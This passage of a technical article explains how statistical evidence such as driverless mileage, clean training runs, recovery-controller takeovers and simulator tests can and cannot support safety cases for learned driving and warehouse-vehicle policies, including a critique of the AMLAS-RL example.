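Each death raises the distance required. The table uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, to extend the calculation.

| Deaths during the test | Highest expected number still plausible at 95% confidence | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
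| 5 | 10.5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.56 billion |

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test, which allows no deaths, because three would be expected over that distance. A fleet ten times safer would pass about three times in four. The test is therefore practical only for a system far safer than human drivers.

Proving a small advantage takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, a difference just large enough to rule out luck at 95% confidence. The paper criticises this estimate, and similar ones from Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That inaccuracy would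 matter if the fleet had two or three deaths, but it makes little difference at 44.

Soon after RAND's report appeared, Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, proposed on a mailing list that crashes be counted instead of deaths (Bishop, 2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*). Crashes are so much more common that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving.

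A low crash rate suggests a low death rate if a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier on average than a human driver's. But a learned driver might avoid nearly all the scrapes that people have in car parks and yet, very rarely, fail to detect a pedestrian while travelling at full speed. Its death rate would then be high despite its low crash rate, and a million miles of driving would probably not reveal this.

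### What has the driverless mileage shown so far?

Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. Over these miles it had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

The second percentage implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With 3 crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is 7.8, which puts the true rate below about 13% of the human rate, provided that the human rate is right. Waymo adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

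*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the US road safety institute IIHS, reports similar results from less data. The researchers excluded incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

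Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. RAND's figure of 275 million miles doesn't apply directly to Waymo, because it is based on a national average, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets and excludes motorways.

The record also includes at least one fatal crash, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes how an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025, with another car behind it, when a human-driven SUV hit them at high speed. One person died in the pile-up.

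A developer may want to leave out crashes that no driver could have avoided. That is fair if the human benchmark leaves them out too, and if someone wrote down the rule before seeing the crashes. Otherwise, there will always be disputes about which crashes to count. For example, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

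The 271 million miles are also difficult to use in a safety case because no single version of the software drove them. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for judging how the service has affected road safety so far, but Waymo relies on a separate set of tests and a safety case to approve a new release.

An update can fail even when it targets a known fault. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall over cars that drove past school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the US road safety regulator later opened an inquiry into the software fix because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March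 2026. Such a fault would barely affect injury statistics, even over hundreds of millions of miles, because a car can pass stopped school buses many times before it hits a child.

### Why does a clean training run prove less?

A fleet may get a new release every few weeks, but during training the policy can change after every episode, so there is no single $p$ to estimate. Let $p_i$ be the chance of a violation in episode $i$, given everything that happened before it. A run without violations still limits the sum of these risks.

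Let $Z_n$ be 1 if the first $n$ episodes were all clean and 0 otherwise, and define

$$M_n=Z_n\,e^{\,p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_n}.$$

This quantity starts at 1. In each clean episode it grows by a factor of $e^{p_n}$, and at the first violation it drops to zero and stays there. A clean episode has probability $1-p_n$, so the expected value after episode $n$ is

$$M_{n-1}\,(1-p_n)\,e^{p_n}\le M_{n-1},$$

because $1-p\le e^{-p}$ for every $p$. Mathematicians call a quantity that can't rise on average a supermartingale.

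After $N$ episodes, the average of $M_N$ over all possible runs is therefore at most 1. Since $M_N$ is never negative, it can reach $1/\alpha$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs. A clean run whose risks added up to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ or more would make it reach that value. So with confidence $1-\alpha$, a clean run means that

$$p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_N<\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

At 95% confidence the right-hand side is 3.0, so the average risk per episode is below $3/N$. This is the rule of three again, applied to the average of all the policies used in training. A similar proof works if there are a few violations. With five, the sum of the per-episode risks is below about 13.

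Suppose the warehouse vehicle trained for 3,000 episodes without a collision. The average training policy then collides at most once in 1,000 episodes. But if the first 2,999 policies carried no risk, the last could collide 95% of the time and one training run in twenty would still have no collisions. The evidence is even weaker if the developers ship the policy produced by the final update, because that policy has never run an episode and its risk isn't included in the average.

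The risk could easily be higher towards the end of training. The methods in earlier sections often let an agent do more as it learns. Budget methods may push the average cost up to its limit, and SafeExplorer lets the robot stray further from its normal pose before the recovery controller takes over. If a policy has only just learned to take a corner quickly, there has been little time to observe what happens when it misjudges one.

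Even if each update changes the policy only slightly, as developers might argue, especially with PPO, small changes at each step can add up within an episode. If an update shifts the probability of some set of actions by 0.1 percentage points at every step, over 1,000 steps it could in principle change the chance of a collision by as much as 63 percentage points. Most updates do far less harm than this, but the limit on the size of an update is not enough to prove it.

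Some training algorithms run many episodes between updates, which gives a little more evidence about each policy. If the last 100 episodes all used the same policy and had no violations, the rule of three puts that policy's risk of a violation per episode below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If the policy is updated after that, the new version needs its own argument.

The bound holds even if the developers decide during training when to stop. But if they train ten vehicles and report only the one with a clean record, they would have to divide $\alpha$ by ten to keep 95% confidence, which raises the limit on the sum from 3.0 to 5.3.

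### Test the last policy, or draw one at random?

One remedy is to freeze the final policy and test it. Bounding its risk at 1 in 1,000 would take another 3,000 episodes without a violation, as many as the whole training run.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of safety if the developers repeat it until something passes. A vehicle that only just misses the target has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team retrains after each failure and tests fourteen such vehicles, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. A safety case should list the failed tests as well as the successful one, and set a stricter confidence level for each new attempt.

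The developers could also use the training record directly by saving every policy from the run and having the vehicle load one at random before each mission. The vehicle's risk on that mission would equal the average risk in training, which the clean run limits to $3/N$. The developers would not have to test the last policy, because the vehicle would seldom use it.

Drawing from all 3,000 saved policies reduces performance, since many of them are early and clumsy. Drawing only from the last 500 would give better deliveries, but the limit on the average risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The developers would have to fix the number 500 before training began, or at least before they looked at the results.

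Choosing one policy at random and installing it permanently gives the same average risk but spreads it much less evenly, because there is a 1 in 3,000 chance that the vehicle will use the worst policy on every mission. With either kind of draw, the bound also assumes that missions resemble the training episodes, with the same floors, the same backup controller and the same amount of random exploration. A customer might reasonably object to the last condition, since the vehicle would still be exploring around the customer's staff.

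### How much is a guarantee of 1 − δ worth?

Developers can also turn to the theorems behind methods such as SafeOpt and SOOPER, which promise safety with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For these methods $\delta$ applies to a whole learning run. It limits the chance that unlucky data lead the agent's error margins to miss the truth, and it applies only if the theorem's assumptions hold. Let $q$ be the chance that at least one of them is false. Then

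$$P(\text{unsafe run})\le\delta+q ,$$

since an unsafe run requires either bad luck with true assumptions or a false assumption.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and the developers think there is a 10% chance that the floor is sometimes more slippery than their model allows. The limit is then 11%. If they lower $\delta$ to one in 100 million, the limit falls to just over 10%. Further work on the algorithm can't lower it much more, but a week spent measuring the floor might.

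Researchers typically set $\delta$ to values such as 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. They could choose much smaller values, because in the usual bounds for Gaussian processes, going from 0.01 to one in 100 million at most doubles the width of the error margins. The margins grow this slowly because the proofs assume that large disturbances are extremely rare. SOOPER's theorem, for example, assumes Gaussian disturbances, and Wendl and colleagues note that they could relax this to a wider class if extreme disturbances are still about as rare as under a bell curve. The agent's data can't confirm this assumption for events that happen once in 100 million runs.

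These values look large compared with safety targets for automated vehicles. According to Topan and colleagues, most such targets require evidence of no more than one fatality in 10 million to 100 million hours. At the less strict end of that range, a car that learns on the road for 100 hours may have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in that time. A $\delta$ of 0.01 is a thousand times larger.

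The comparison is rough, because a run that breaks the guarantee won't necessarily hurt anyone. Also, $\delta$ is only an upper limit on the chance of such a run, and the real chance may be far smaller. But a developer whose only evidence is the theorem can't claim that it is below $\delta$.

The distinction matters more when a whole fleet uses the same learned model. For 1,000 cars, a $\delta$ of 0.01 allows a 1% chance that all of them are unsafe together, rather than predicting that about ten will be unsafe.

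### How many recoveries does a backup need?

For a system with a recovery controller, engineers can split the rate of harm into two parts:

$$\text{harm per hour}=\text{interventions per hour}\times\text{failure on demand}.$$

Failure on demand is the share of interventions in which the controller fails. The formula counts each failed recovery as harm and omits accidents in which the controller never took over, so their rate must be added.

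If the target is one harmful failure per million hours and the controller has to take over once an hour, it can fail in at most one of every million takeovers. By the rule of three, showing this requires about 3 million takeovers in a row without a failure, or 342 years of operation. Current results for learned robots fall far short of this target. On the simulated Ant, Daneshmand and colleagues found that 8.7% of takeovers ended in a fall. At one takeover an hour, that would mean a fall about every 11 or 12 hours.

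A better policy makes the controller much easier to verify. If the policy needs help only once in 10,000 hours, the controller can be allowed to fail 1% of the time, and 300 recoveries without a failure would show that it fails no more often than that. The developers must also show that interventions are this rare, which takes about 30,000 hours without one. Each of the two results has a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they give only 90% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, the developers need about 370 recoveries and 37,000 hours.

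This replaces 3 million hours of testing with 37,000 only if the developers stage the interventions, for instance by shoving a robot off balance or driving another car across a self-driving car's path on a test track. At one intervention every 10,000 hours, 300 of them would take 3 million hours to occur naturally. The developers then have to argue in the safety case that the staged emergencies are as difficult as the real ones. This is hard when the policy gets into trouble mainly in situations that nobody thought of, since the developers won't stage those.

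The two parts can also share a cause. An icy floor may make the policy slip more often and stop the recovery controller from catching it. If the developers measured the controller's failure on demand only on a dry floor, multiplying the two numbers would greatly underestimate the rate of harm.

### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

The rule of three doesn't take into account what developers already know about a new policy, which is usually something. They may have reviewed the design, tested an earlier version and watched thousands of training episodes. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with new test results, but it normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible collision rate, and few engineers could defend one in detail.

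Conservative Bayesian inference, which Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues have applied to autonomous vehicles, requires developers to commit to only a single statement, such as "we are 80% sure that the collision rate is at most 1 in 10,000 missions". The method then gives the confidence under the least favourable of all the priors that agree with this statement.

Write $\theta$ for the developers' initial confidence that the rate is at most $\epsilon$, and $p$ for the higher rate that the safety case has to rule out. After $n$ clean missions, the lowest possible confidence that the true rate is at most $p$ is about

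$$\frac{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon n}+(1-\theta)\,e^{-pn}} .$$

The least favourable prior allows two possibilities. The vehicle's collision rate is either $\epsilon$, the highest rate consistent with the developers' belief, or slightly above $p$, which makes it just too dangerous. Of all the vehicles that should fail, one with a rate just above $p$ is the hardest to detect because it collides least often.

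Suppose that the target is 1 collision in 1,000 missions.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean missions needed to be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |

The rule of three requires 3,000. Strong earlier evidence can therefore replace most of the testing, but weak evidence does not reduce it. The 95% here is a degree of belief about this vehicle, whereas in the rule of three it is the reliability of the test.

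For clean missions to add confidence, the developers must already be confident that the vehicle is better than the target. If they say only that they are 80% sure it meets the target, so that $\epsilon=p$, the formula gives 80% however many clean missions follow. This is because the least favourable prior puts the good vehicle and the bad one on either side of the target, too close together for any test to tell them apart.

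This simple version also fails after a single collision. The least favourable prior can assign every good vehicle a collision rate of zero, so one collision proves that this vehicle is bad and the confidence falls to zero. To avoid this, the developers have to add a lower limit below which they don't believe any real vehicle's collision rate could fall.

The argument depends on whether they can justify $\theta$. If they claim 80% when their evidence supports only 50%, they will report 95% confidence after 1,730 clean missions when they should report 83%. They also can't count the same missions in both $\theta$ and $n$.

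A clean exploration record could help justify a value for $\theta$, but no formula converts 3,000 clean training episodes into a figure such as 80%. The developers would first have to show that the record still applies to the policy they ship and to the customer's floor. An assessor who doubts this could set $\theta$ at 50% or lower, and the developers would then need at least as many test missions as they would with no training record.

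## Which claims in a safety case can safe exploration support?

Suppose that the warehouse vehicle first learned in a simulator and then trained for 3,000 episodes on the customer's floor, where a recovery controller caught its mistakes. Its developers now have a log of every episode. They might use it to support any of these claims:

- Training on the physical vehicle carries an acceptable risk.
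- The recovery controller works when it takes over.
- The limits of the ODD are in the right place.
- The frozen policy is safe.

### Is the training itself safe enough?

When the safety case covers training itself, the training log is direct evidence. But the developers need permission before the first episode, when the log doesn't exist yet and they have only the exploration method and their reasons for believing its assumptions.

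*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) includes an example simple enough to check by hand. A simulated car learns to drive around a block, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. An action filter detects walls within 60 pixels and keeps the car from hitting them. The car never crashed during training with the filter, but a car without it was still crashing at the end of training. At its sharpest turn, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels, so it has plenty of room to turn away from a wall 60 pixels ahead. Anyone could calculate this before training starts, which is when the developers of a real car would need to know it.

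For the warehouse, the developers would need a similar calculation based on measured braking and friction. The log becomes useful once training is under way. They can begin at walking pace on an empty floor and raise the speed limit each time they log 500 episodes without a surprise. Each stage is evidence that the next is safe only if driving faster brings no new hazard, such as a load tipping over in corners.

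A count of violations can also leave out some of the risk. If a technician walks onto the floor 3,000 times to reset the vehicle, the safety case has to cover those walks, even though the agent's log does not include them.

### Does the recovery controller work when it takes over?

To support this claim, the developers need many takeovers, a reliable count of the failures among them, and reasons to think that takeovers in service will be no harder. Exploration produces many takeovers. If the vehicle needed two per episode, the log's 3,000 episodes contain 6,000. If none of those ended in a collision, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 2,000. A finished policy that needs a takeover on one mission in 100 would take 600,000 missions to produce as many.

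Exploration also produces emergencies that engineers might not have thought to stage. But policies other than the finished one caused them, and the experiments on Ant showed that the same controller can do much worse with a different policy. Training may remove the easy cases first, so that the finished policy's takeovers are rarer but harder. Developers can check for this by sorting the logged takeovers, for example by speed. If only 60 of the 6,000 takeovers began above 1.5 m/s, a record with no failures supports only an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate at those speeds.

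Takeovers count only if they involved the shipped version of the controller. If engineers fixed a fault in the controller after episode 2,000, only the last 1,000 episodes count. They contain 2,000 takeovers, so the limit rises to about 1 in 670.

### Are the limits of the ODD in the right place?

The best argument for using exploration data to set the limits of the ODD is that it can include many more cases near those limits than ordinary deliveries do. Suppose the ODD allows ramps of up to 4 degrees. To defend that number, the developers have to show that the vehicle is safe at 4 degrees and that it will detect a steeper ramp and stay off it. If one delivery in 1,000 takes a steep ramp near top speed, 3,000 deliveries include about three such cases. An agent that deliberately tests the edge of its safe region might do this in every tenth episode, which gives 300 cases in 3,000 episodes,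 and the log records the speeds at which the wheels began to slip.

The main objection is that other policies made those visits, and they reached the ramp at different speeds and angles from the final policy. How much this matters depends on what went wrong. If the wheels lost grip on painted concrete with a 50 kg load, the failure mostly reflects the tyres and the floor, and it applies to any policy. If an early policy lost control because it steered too late, the failure shows little about the final policy.

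The agent also can't explore every condition in the ODD. It can try different speeds and turns, but it can't make it rain, dim the lights or bring in a crowd of temporary workers. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. They vary the rain, fog, angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. With three or four levels of each, there are 1,728 combinations. If the warehouse had as many, 3,000 episodes would cover each fewer than twice on average. Paterson and colleagues add that it is still a research question how to show that an ODD description is complete.

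Exploration is better at showing that a limit is too generous than at confirming that the limit is safe. If the vehicle repeatedly slides on 3-degree ramps, the developers have to tighten the limit or fix the problem. Even if it never slides, they still have to test the final policy on the ramps, including in conditions that didn't come up in training.

### Is the frozen policy safe?

A developer could make a similar argument for the policy. After 1,000 ordinary missions, it may have encountered a slippery corner only once. During training, however, earlier versions of the policy encountered hundreds of slippery corners on the real floor, and the learning algorithm adjusted the policy after each one.

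This is a good reason to expect safe behaviour, but not a measurement of it. Let $w$ be the share of missions on which the frozen policy gets into a certain kind of difficult situation, and $f$ the chance that it then has a collision. These situations add $wf$ to its collision rate. The log records how often earlier policies got into these situations and how often those policies then had collisions, so it measures neither $w$ nor $f$ for the frozen policy.

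The log can still supply test cases. The developers can recreate the situations in which earlier policies lost control, put the frozen policy into them and count its failures. Suppose that the frozen policy got into such situations on 60 of 3,000 ordinary test missions and had no collisions in 500 recreated ones. Then $w$, the chance that a mission leads to such a situation, is at most about 2.5%, and $f$, the chance that the policy then has a collision, is at most about 0.6%, each with 95% confidence. Multiplying these bounds gives a rate of at most about 1 such collision in 6,700 missions, with 90% confidence. With ordinary missions alone, the developers would need about 15,000 without such a collision to establish the same bound. They must then add the risk from situations that the log doesn't contain, for which they still depend on ordinary test missions.

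The recreated situations also need some variety. Paterson and colleagues want the data for final verification to contain more hard cases than ordinary use would, as long as the cases are realistic. They also insist that verification be independent of development. The policy was trained on the situations in the log, so repeating them exactly would partly test memorization. A separate team should therefore change the loads, positions and lighting.

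### From a system that keeps learning to a finished component

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed a safety argument for systems that go on learning in service. They argue that such a system is acceptably safe if it is always in one of these conditions:

- It is in a safe configuration.
- It is changing its behaviour safely, without introducing a new hazard.
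- It is moving safely to a fail-safe state.
- It is in that fail-safe state.

An exploration record is directly relevant to whether a learned controller changes safely, because each change comes from learning. Bragg and Habli left open what evidence each part of the safety case needs. They also warned against restricting learning too much, because a system that can never make a mistake may never learn which action is safest. They suggested learning in simulation but noted the sim-to-real gap.

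They also wanted systems to monitor themselves for warning signs of an accident. For the warehouse vehicle, a rise in takeovers per shift could be such a sign, and the exploration log could help the developers decide how large a rise should stop the vehicle.

In 2021, a group at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component during its development, which usually ends before release. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for that part. In the version that Paterson and colleagues describe, the training history goes into a development log, which supports the claim that the development process was appropriate. The claim that the model meets its safety requirements depends mainly on verification. An exploration record therefore belongs in the development log and can't replace verification.

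AMLAS was made for supervised learning. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) applies AMLAS to a reinforcement learning policy that another team had already trained. The policy drives a Quanser QCar, a scaled-down research car, across a four-way junction without traffic lights. Up to three other cars cross at the same time, at 0.3 to 1.5 m/s. Because the system already existed, Sivakumar used the stages on scope, requirements and deployment and left out those on data, learning and verification.

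One requirement was that the car avoid collisions at least 96% of the time. Sivakumar cites the hardware results in the other team's paper, which cover four scenarios, as evidence both for this and that the policy works once installed in the car. If the team ran each scenario once, four crossings without a collision would still be compatible with a collision rate as high as about 53%, at 95% confidence. Supporting the 96% figure at the same confidence takes 74 crossings without a collision. The safety case is still useful as a public example, because companies rarely publish complete ones.

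### A vehicle that only just passed

In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues published AMLAS-RL, which adapts the six stages to reinforcement learning. Their delivery vehicle goes through them as follows:

1. Scope: the team sets the requirements on reaching the goal, time in unsafe zones and collisions. The vehicle has 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.
2. Requirements: the policy has full control of the vehicle, so the requirements apply to it unchanged.
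3. Data: the team writes plans for training and testing instead of collecting a dataset. Training starts with 500 episodes, with every object placed at random. An episode can last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy allows, to give the agent more room to explore.
4. Learning: the policy earns reward for progress towards the goal and loses it for collisions and time in unsafe zones. The developers then run 1,000 test trials.
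5. Verification: a separate team runs 500 random trials and 250 that begin 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also builds a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's missions from another 5,000 trials. The developers can't see this plan in advance.
6. Deployment: engineers test the policy as part of the whole delivery system. This vehicle never got that far.

| | Required | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random trials | 250 starts near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
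|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle met its requirements in the random trials but not when it started near the obstacle, and they recommend going back to the third stage. That is the right decision, but even the random trials don't show that the vehicle met the first two requirements.

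In the developers' trials, 602 of 1,000 missions reached the goal. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 57% to 63%, so the trials don't demonstrate that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. A vehicle with a true rate of 59% would reach the goal at least 602 times in about 23% of such 1,000-mission tests. To support the requirement with 95% confidence, the vehicle would have had to reach the goal about 626 times.

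Adding the other random trials doesn't settle the question. Even if we count the model's 60.4% as the result of 5,000 ordinary trials, pooling all 6,500 gives an interval from about 59% to 62%. At an observed rate of 60.4%, the team would need roughly 40,000 trials to settle it, which is feasible in a simulator.

The failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain. A vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would have about a one in four chance of reaching the goal on 57.6% or fewer of 250 missions. The requirement also does not specify whether the 60% applies to each kind of start or to the average over all missions. If it is an average, the team needs to know how often deliveries will begin that close to an obstacle.

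The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results are averages. With an average of 15.94, anywhere from none to 76% of the missions could have exceeded the limit. The average of 23.48 steps near the obstacle shows that the requirement was not met there, because at least one of those missions must have exceeded 20. To verify the requirement, the team should count the missions that exceed the limit and decide how many it will accept. The training plan already records the time in unsafe zones for each episode, and doing the same in testing would be enough.

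The collision requirement has better support. A rate of 7.56% in 1,000 trials has an upper confidence limit of about 9%, which is below 10%. But 7.56% of 1,000 is 75.6 collisions, so the percentage or the number of trials must be wrong. The 19 collisions in 250 trials near the obstacle are compatible with a true rate of about 11%.

### Checking the formulas

The mathematical model describes each moment of a mission by the energy left, the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and a number $m$. In the definition of the states, $m=2$ means that the vehicle has hit the obstacle, and $m=3$ means that it has reached the goal. Imrie and colleagues then ask the model-checking software to test

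$$C_1:\ P[m=2]\ge 0.6,\qquad C_2:\ P[m=3]\le 0.1 .$$

$C_1$ is meant to test whether the vehicle reaches the goal and $C_2$ whether it avoids collisions, but the two numbers are swapped. As printed, the formulas require the vehicle to hit the obstacle on at least 60% of missions and reach the goal on at most 10%. A third formula adds up the time in unsafe zones until $m=2$. Under the printed definition, it would keep counting until a collision, although most missions end without one. It should stop counting when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or runs out of energy.

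The reported results make sense only with the numbers the right way round, so this is probably a misprint rather than a calculation error. The reward formula has a similar slip. As printed, it subtracts a cost that is already negative, so the vehicle would earn 10 points for hitting the obstacle. An assessor would still have to compare the formulas with the code before accepting the results.

Correcting the formulas would not verify the limit on unsafe steps, because the third formula also calculates an average. The team could add a counter of unsafe steps to the model's state and calculate the probability that the count exceeds 20. They would also have to justify leaving out the vehicle's speed and the direction it is facing, because without these the model does not distinguish a vehicle driving towards the obstacle from one driving away from it at the same distance.

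### When passengers can give instructions

Vision-language-action models are a newer kind of driving policy that turns camera images and written instructions into driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two reusable arguments for them. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Each argument divides its claim by driving situation, such as waiting at a junction, overtaking or reversing.

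The car must be able to follow safe instructions as well as refuse dangerous ones, because a car that refused every instruction would be useless. Hazard analysis normally considers only dangerous events, so Yu and colleagues extended it to list safe instructions and their expected results. They applied the method to SimLingo, a system that drives in the CARLA simulator. Their safety case names CARLA as the setting, so its claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe doesn't extend to public roads. They plan to cover ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions later.

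If a controller takes instructions, its operational design domain includes the instructions people might give it, and exploration may not cover them all. A car may have practised reversing thousands of times without a passenger ever telling it to reverse towards a pedestrian. Its exploration record would then be evidence about how well it reverses, but not about whether it would refuse that instruction.

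### An argument that uses the log properly

The warehouse developers' log is most useful in the branch of the safety case that covers the recovery controller. They have too few takeovers above 1.5 m/s, so they limit their claim about the controller to lower speeds. The numbers are invented.

- Claim: when the recovery controller takes over, the vehicle hits something on at most 1 occasion in 200.
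- Conditions: the customer's dry, level floor, speeds up to 1.5 m/s and loads up to 50 kg.
- Evidence from exploration: 5,900 takeovers under these conditions, all with the controller and trigger that will ship, and no collisions. The developers sorted them into four groups by speed (high or low) and load (heavy or light), and each group contains at least 900.
- Evidence from the frozen policy: 40 takeovers in 2,000 test missions, with no collisions. Each began at a speed, turning rate and load that also occurred in the training takeovers.
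- Argument: with 900 clean takeovers in each group, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 200 in all four. The limit therefore holds for whatever mix of the groups the frozen policy produces.

The frozen policy may have more takeovers at high speed or under heavy load than the earlier policies. Sorting the takeovers by speed and load accounts for this difference, which answers part of the objection that they came from other policies. The argument still assumes that, within each group, the controller is no more likely to fail with the frozen policy than with the earlier ones. It also assumes that the takeovers are independent and that the floor, tyres, brakes and sensors stay the same.

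A defeater is a reason why an argument might fail even if its evidence is genuine. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, include general templates for defeaters, so that engineers consider them while they write the case. Likely ones here include:

| Possible defeater | What the developers can do |
|---|---|
| A technician pressed the emergency stop just before some collisions | Count each of these takeovers as a failure |
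| The frozen policy turns more sharply before takeovers than most earlier policies did | Compare the turning rates and recreate the sharpest turns |
| Many takeovers happened at the same corner on the same afternoon | Count each cluster once |
| The vehicle had new tyres during training | Repeat some takeovers with worn tyres and set a wear limit |
| A dirty sensor misleads the policy and the controller together | Test with dirty sensors, or give the trigger its own sensor |

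This branch doesn't cover collisions in which the controller never takes over. The developers need separate evidence that the trigger fires in time, and they still have to test the frozen policy together with the controller.

### What has to be redone after retraining?

If the developers later retrain the policy to take shorter routes but do not change the recovery controller or the trigger, some of their evidence remains valid.

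| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Measurements of friction and braking | Keep, if the vehicle and floor are the same |
| Takeovers recorded during exploration | Keep, but check that the new policy's takeovers are similar |
| Test missions with the frozen policy, including its takeovers | Repeat in full |
| Recreated difficult situations | Repeat with new variations |
| Tests on the vehicle's own computer | Repeat |
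| Hazard analysis and limits of the ODD | Review, and redo any part that the new behaviour affects |

Developers can easily overlook tests on the vehicle's computer, but Paterson and colleagues require deployment checks for every update. In their example, engineers have to compress a model to fit a smaller computer, which can make it less accurate. If the developers also change the recovery controller or its trigger, they can no longer count the old takeovers as evidence and need new ones for this branch of the safety case.

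Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. If the model changes, a safety case for a frozen system no longer describes the system in use. This could affect a driving system that uses such a model to follow spoken instructions, so its developers would need a fixed version of the model and a way to detect changes.

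Verification tests also become less independent once the developers know about them. After the result near the obstacle, Imrie and colleagues' development team would naturally add such starts to the training plan. The retrained vehicle might then do well at 0.2 to 0.3 metres without improving in other tight spaces. The verification team can repeat the old test to check that the fault is gone, but it needs new hard cases, unknown to the developers, to find out whether the policy has improved overall.

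## How much do results from a simulator say about the physical system?

All the test results for the AMLAS-RL delivery vehicle came from a simulator that Imrie and colleagues assume is exact, although no real simulator is. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the differences between simulation and reality from their effect on a particular policy's performance. Developers can't remove all the differences, but they don't need to if the policy can tolerate those that remain.

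For a safety case, the important quantity is the difference in cost or violations between the simulator and the physical system, which can be small even if the simulator is crude. A simulated warehouse with walls of the wrong colour may be adequate for a vehicle that steers by range sensors, but a small error in simulated tyre grip could lead the same vehicle to crash.

### Which errors move the edge of the safe region?

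Aljalbout and colleagues list many sources of error. They affect the safe region in different ways.

| Source | What simulators often leave out or simplify | Effect on the safe region |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Patchy friction, bending parts, wear, a battery whose voltage drops under load | Weaker brakes or motors shrink it |
| Actuation and delay | Slow motor response, hidden filters in the motor's firmware, lost or late messages | Delay shrinks it |
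| Other people | Irrational or unusual behaviour; simulated people tend to follow fixed patterns | Harder braking by a car ahead shrinks it |
| Sensing | Interference, lens effects, errors that persist from one reading to the next | The edge stays put, but the vehicle misjudges how close it is |

If the simulator gives the car 20 metres from a wall brakes that respond instantly and slow it at 6 m/s², its highest safe speed is 15.5 m/s. If the real brakes manage only 5 m/s² and take 0.2 seconds to respond, the limit falls to 13.2 m/s. A policy that learned in the simulator to brake from 15.5 m/s at the last possible moment would hit the real wall at about 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h.

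Assumptions about other drivers can move the edge just as far. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the one behind reacts at once and can brake at 6 m/s². If simulated drivers never brake harder than 4 m/s², the car behind can safely follow at any distance. If a real driver in front brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind needs a gap of at least 8.3 metres.

A sensor that reads 2 metres too far doesn't change how quickly the car can stop, but it does make the calculated speed limit too high. When the car is 18 metres from the wall, the sensor reads 20 metres, which gives a limit of 15.5 m/s with the simulated brakes instead of 14.7 m/s.

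Safety equipment can also widen the gap. Real robots often have virtual walls, or slow to a halt when they lose communication, and developers rarely simulate either. A policy may react badly to an intervention it never encountered in training.

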